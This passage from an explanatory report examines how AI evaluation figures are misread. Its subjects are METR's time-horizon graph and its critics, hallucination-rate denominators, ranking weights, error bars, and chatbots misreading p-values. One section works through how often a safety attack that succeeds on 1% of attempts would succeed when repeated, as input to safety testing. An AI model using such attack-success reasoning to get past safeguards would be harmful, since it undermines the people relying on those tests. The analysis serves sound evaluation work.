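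Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch of METR's graph where this is a practical problem. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from the results of 26 models, then compared it with how long the task took humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily as human time doubled, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

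Their curves, which allow for this flat stretch, predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures they tried. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without using human time, the points almost exactly matched METR's after rescaling. The graph may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its estimates in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

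Nguyen and Fithian also suggest plotting the chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes or 4 hours, against release date. Exponential growth is harder to see on such a chart, but it seems clearly better for a manager with a four-hour task to assign, because it shows the probability they need rather than a horizon they might treat as a limit.

### Misreadings of the graph

Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark Thompson quotes in a newsletter. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that the magazine called METR's graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

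A model's five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours. Readers can easily mistake it for how long the model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work. A model that solves a thousand separate one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times, since a thousand people could have divided the problems among themselves.

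Readers can also misjudge whose working time the figure reflects. METR's professionals were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. The figure also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The January note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world as about two minutes.

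Some of the boldest readings of the graph concern jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that share it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, and The Star reports that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The graph doesn't measure whether AI can replace workers or departments. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The January note adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work a company can automate, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to resolve.

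These accounts come from people who watched a public debate, so they show that the misreadings occur but not how common they are. Nobody appears to have given the graph to a sample of readers and asked them what a five-hour horizon means, though the experiment would be cheap.

### How much the exact figures can bear

Critics of the METR graph often start with the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which frontier models' horizons moved through during 2025. If a developer's model happened to do well on a few of these tasks, its plotted horizon could rise a lot.

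In January 2026, METR announced that it had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

The March note shows how far the figure for one model can move. These are some of its results for Opus 4.6:

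| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the model's 50% horizon falls in the second row, even though the results there are better than its real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon drops to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

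Leaving out the public tasks had a large effect mainly because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on five public research-engineering tasks. This could mean that it had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. All the figures in the table fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest only just does. The interval is therefore a better summary than "12 hours", the number most readers will remember.

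METR's main reply to such criticism is that the trend matters more than any one point. When horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error in one of them barely changes the slope. An independent reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

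A trend that has been stable so far can be consistent with very different futures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to METR's data and finds that they are similar over the past but diverge widely in their forecasts. The January note acknowledges a similar problem with forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that uses the trend. Changing one assumption about how quickly growth accelerates moves the group's predicted date for a fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050. Extending the trend a few years ahead on a chart requires choosing one of these futures, and the error bars rarely include the uncertainty in that choice.

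Another objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from a separate index of model ability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The objection itself is hard to dispute, and METR agrees with it. METR's own research found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

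METR published a new version of the graph on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The January note gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months. Over a year, horizons would grow tenfold at the newer rate, compared with three- to fourfold at the long-run rate.

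The old suite could not have supported a figure of a week, because METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on work that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which a reader who sees only the rising line will miss.

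### Rates and their denominators

A percentage on a dashboard is a share of something, and readers often have to work out what. Suppose a safety test finds that a model gives in to a certain attack on 1% of attempts. An attacker who can try 100 times will care about the chance that at least one attempt works. If the attempts are independent, that chance is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the attack instead works 10% of the time on one in ten versions of the model and never on the others, the average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen version have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack always works on one version in a hundred and never on the rest, the chance stays at 1% however many times it is repeated.

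Real results are often correlated in this way. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all passed or all failed for 83% of the pairs of model and task. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances of success that the METR-style curve predicts, this would have happened for about 60%. For a safety report, evaluators can avoid the guesswork by running the 100 attempts and reporting both the success rate per attempt and the share of targets for which at least one attempt succeeded.

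The "hallucination rate" that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes is another case where the denominator matters. Many readers will take it as the share of a model's answers that are false. In fact it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, which include those it declined to answer. To convert it into a share of all questions, use

wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

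Here are two invented models with 100 questions each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 8 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 12% | 24% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 13% | 38% |

Model A has the worse hallucination rate but gives half as many wrong answers. The published rate is a sensible measure of whether a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly, and a developer trying to improve that behavior should watch it. An overseer checking an answer needs the last row, which gives the chance that an answer like this one is wrong. If the accuracy is printed beside the hallucination rate, a reader can calculate all three rates. It seems very likely that some people confuse them, since people often confuse the two conditional probabilities in the mammography problem, but there is no direct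 test with this measure.

### Averages, weights, grades and ranks

Combining many results into one number always involves choices that the number doesn't show. METR, for example, averages task lengths using the geometric mean, because a single slow attempt can distort the ordinary average. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 4, is 2 hours. The January note estimates that switching to the ordinary average would raise average times by about 25%. A chart using the new average would show longer horizons even though no model had become more capable.

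An overall result depends partly on how its parts are weighted. METR's tasks come in families of up to 20 similar tasks, and it divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task with no similar tasks, instead of 16 times. The weighting has little effect in this case, since removing it changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

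Weights matter more when a dashboard combines different qualities. If one model scores 90 for ability and 60 for safety, and a rival scores 70 and 76, equal weights put the first model ahead by 75 to 73. Raising the weight on safety to 60% puts the rival ahead by 73.6 to 72. A buyer who sees only the ranking is therefore accepting someone else's view of how much safety should count. A dashboard that lets people adjust the weights shows them how the ranking depends on that choice, provided they understand what the controls do.

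Grades hide differences within a band and exaggerate differences at its edges. The industry consortium MLCommons grades chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent" in its AILuminate safety benchmark. A system earns "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference system. One "Good" system can therefore give almost three times as many unsafe answers as another, while two nearly identical systems on either side of a cutoff get different grades. Because "Good" means about as safe as the reference system, a system with that grade may still not be safe enough for a children's app.

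Ranks don't show the size of the gap between models or whether the top model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

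A ranking can also leave out models. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had not published a time horizon, and it warns against treating its graph as a complete record. The top point on such a chart is the best model measured, which may not be the best available.

### Error bars and overlapping intervals

Error bars can correct some of these problems, but only if readers know which uncertainty they cover. METR calculates its error bars by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing a random selection of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. The interval leaves out errors in the human times, and including them would widen it by about 14%,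 according to ErnestScribbler. It also can't cover the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.

The interval "5.3 to 66 hours" means that METR is unsure at what task length Opus 4.6 reaches 50% success. It doesn't mean that the model can handle any task up to 66 hours. Readers of the boulder experiment's confidence intervals made a similar mistake when they mistook a precise estimate of the average for certainty about a single slide.

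For an ordinary benchmark with n independent questions and a share p of correct answers, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%, give or take 3.5 points. Another that answers 415 correctly scores 83%, give or take 3.3. Because both models answered the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question than to check whether these intervals overlap. Suppose the second model alone was right on 20 questions and the first alone on 5. The difference is then 3 points, give or take 1.9, which is good evidence that the second model is better on questions like these. Many readers who saw only the two overlapping intervals would conclude that the models are indistinguishable.

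Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends making this paired comparison and reporting a standard error for every score. It also warns that the simple formula gives an error bar that is too narrow when questions come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. METR resamples whole families of tasks for the same reason.

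Small gaps on a leaderboard are still not meaningful. According to the January note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous record when the error bars have historically been a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because their results on the same tasks are correlated, but not precise enough to establish a 10% difference.

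### Language models as readers of p-values

Language models increasingly summarise results like these for people, and they can misread the statistics too. Researchers often report a comparison with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. They often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but that cutoff is a convention. With a standard error of one point, a lead of 2.05 points has a p-value of 0.04 and a lead of 1.88 points has a p-value of 0.06, so the evidence for the two leads is nearly the same.

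*Artificial Intelligence and Dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude interpret results differently depending on which side of 0.05 or 0.10 the p-value falls. The models often did, as many human researchers do. Adding principles from the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values to the prompt didn't fix this and may have made it worse. Newer and larger versions were not reliably better.

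The study used descriptions of research results, not AI evaluations, and current models may do better. A model summarising a safety test could misreport "three more failures per hundred, p = 0.06" as "no difference in safety". Whether this happens in practice is untested, but an easy precaution is to give the model the size of the difference and its interval, and leave out the word "significant".

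### From misreading to decisions

The experiments show that an axis or an error bar can distort how people read data, and some show effects on small bets and purchases. The COVID-19 experiments come closest to policy, but their results conflict. There seems to be no published controlled experiment in which people saw the same AI evaluation in different formats and then made a deployment or policy decision. Claims that the time-horizon graph has pushed governments or companies towards particular choices therefore rest on what people say influenced them. Many of these people also saw new products, forecasts and news reports, so the graph's effect is hard to isolate.

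Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit people who buy or regulate AI systems and randomly show them one model's results as a 50% horizon, an 80% horizon or a success rate on tasks like their own. Each person would decide whether to approve the model for a specific job and estimate how often it would fail. If decisions differed but estimates didn't, the format would be changing how much risk people accept. If the estimates differed too, some readers would be misunderstanding the evidence, and a clearer chart might help.
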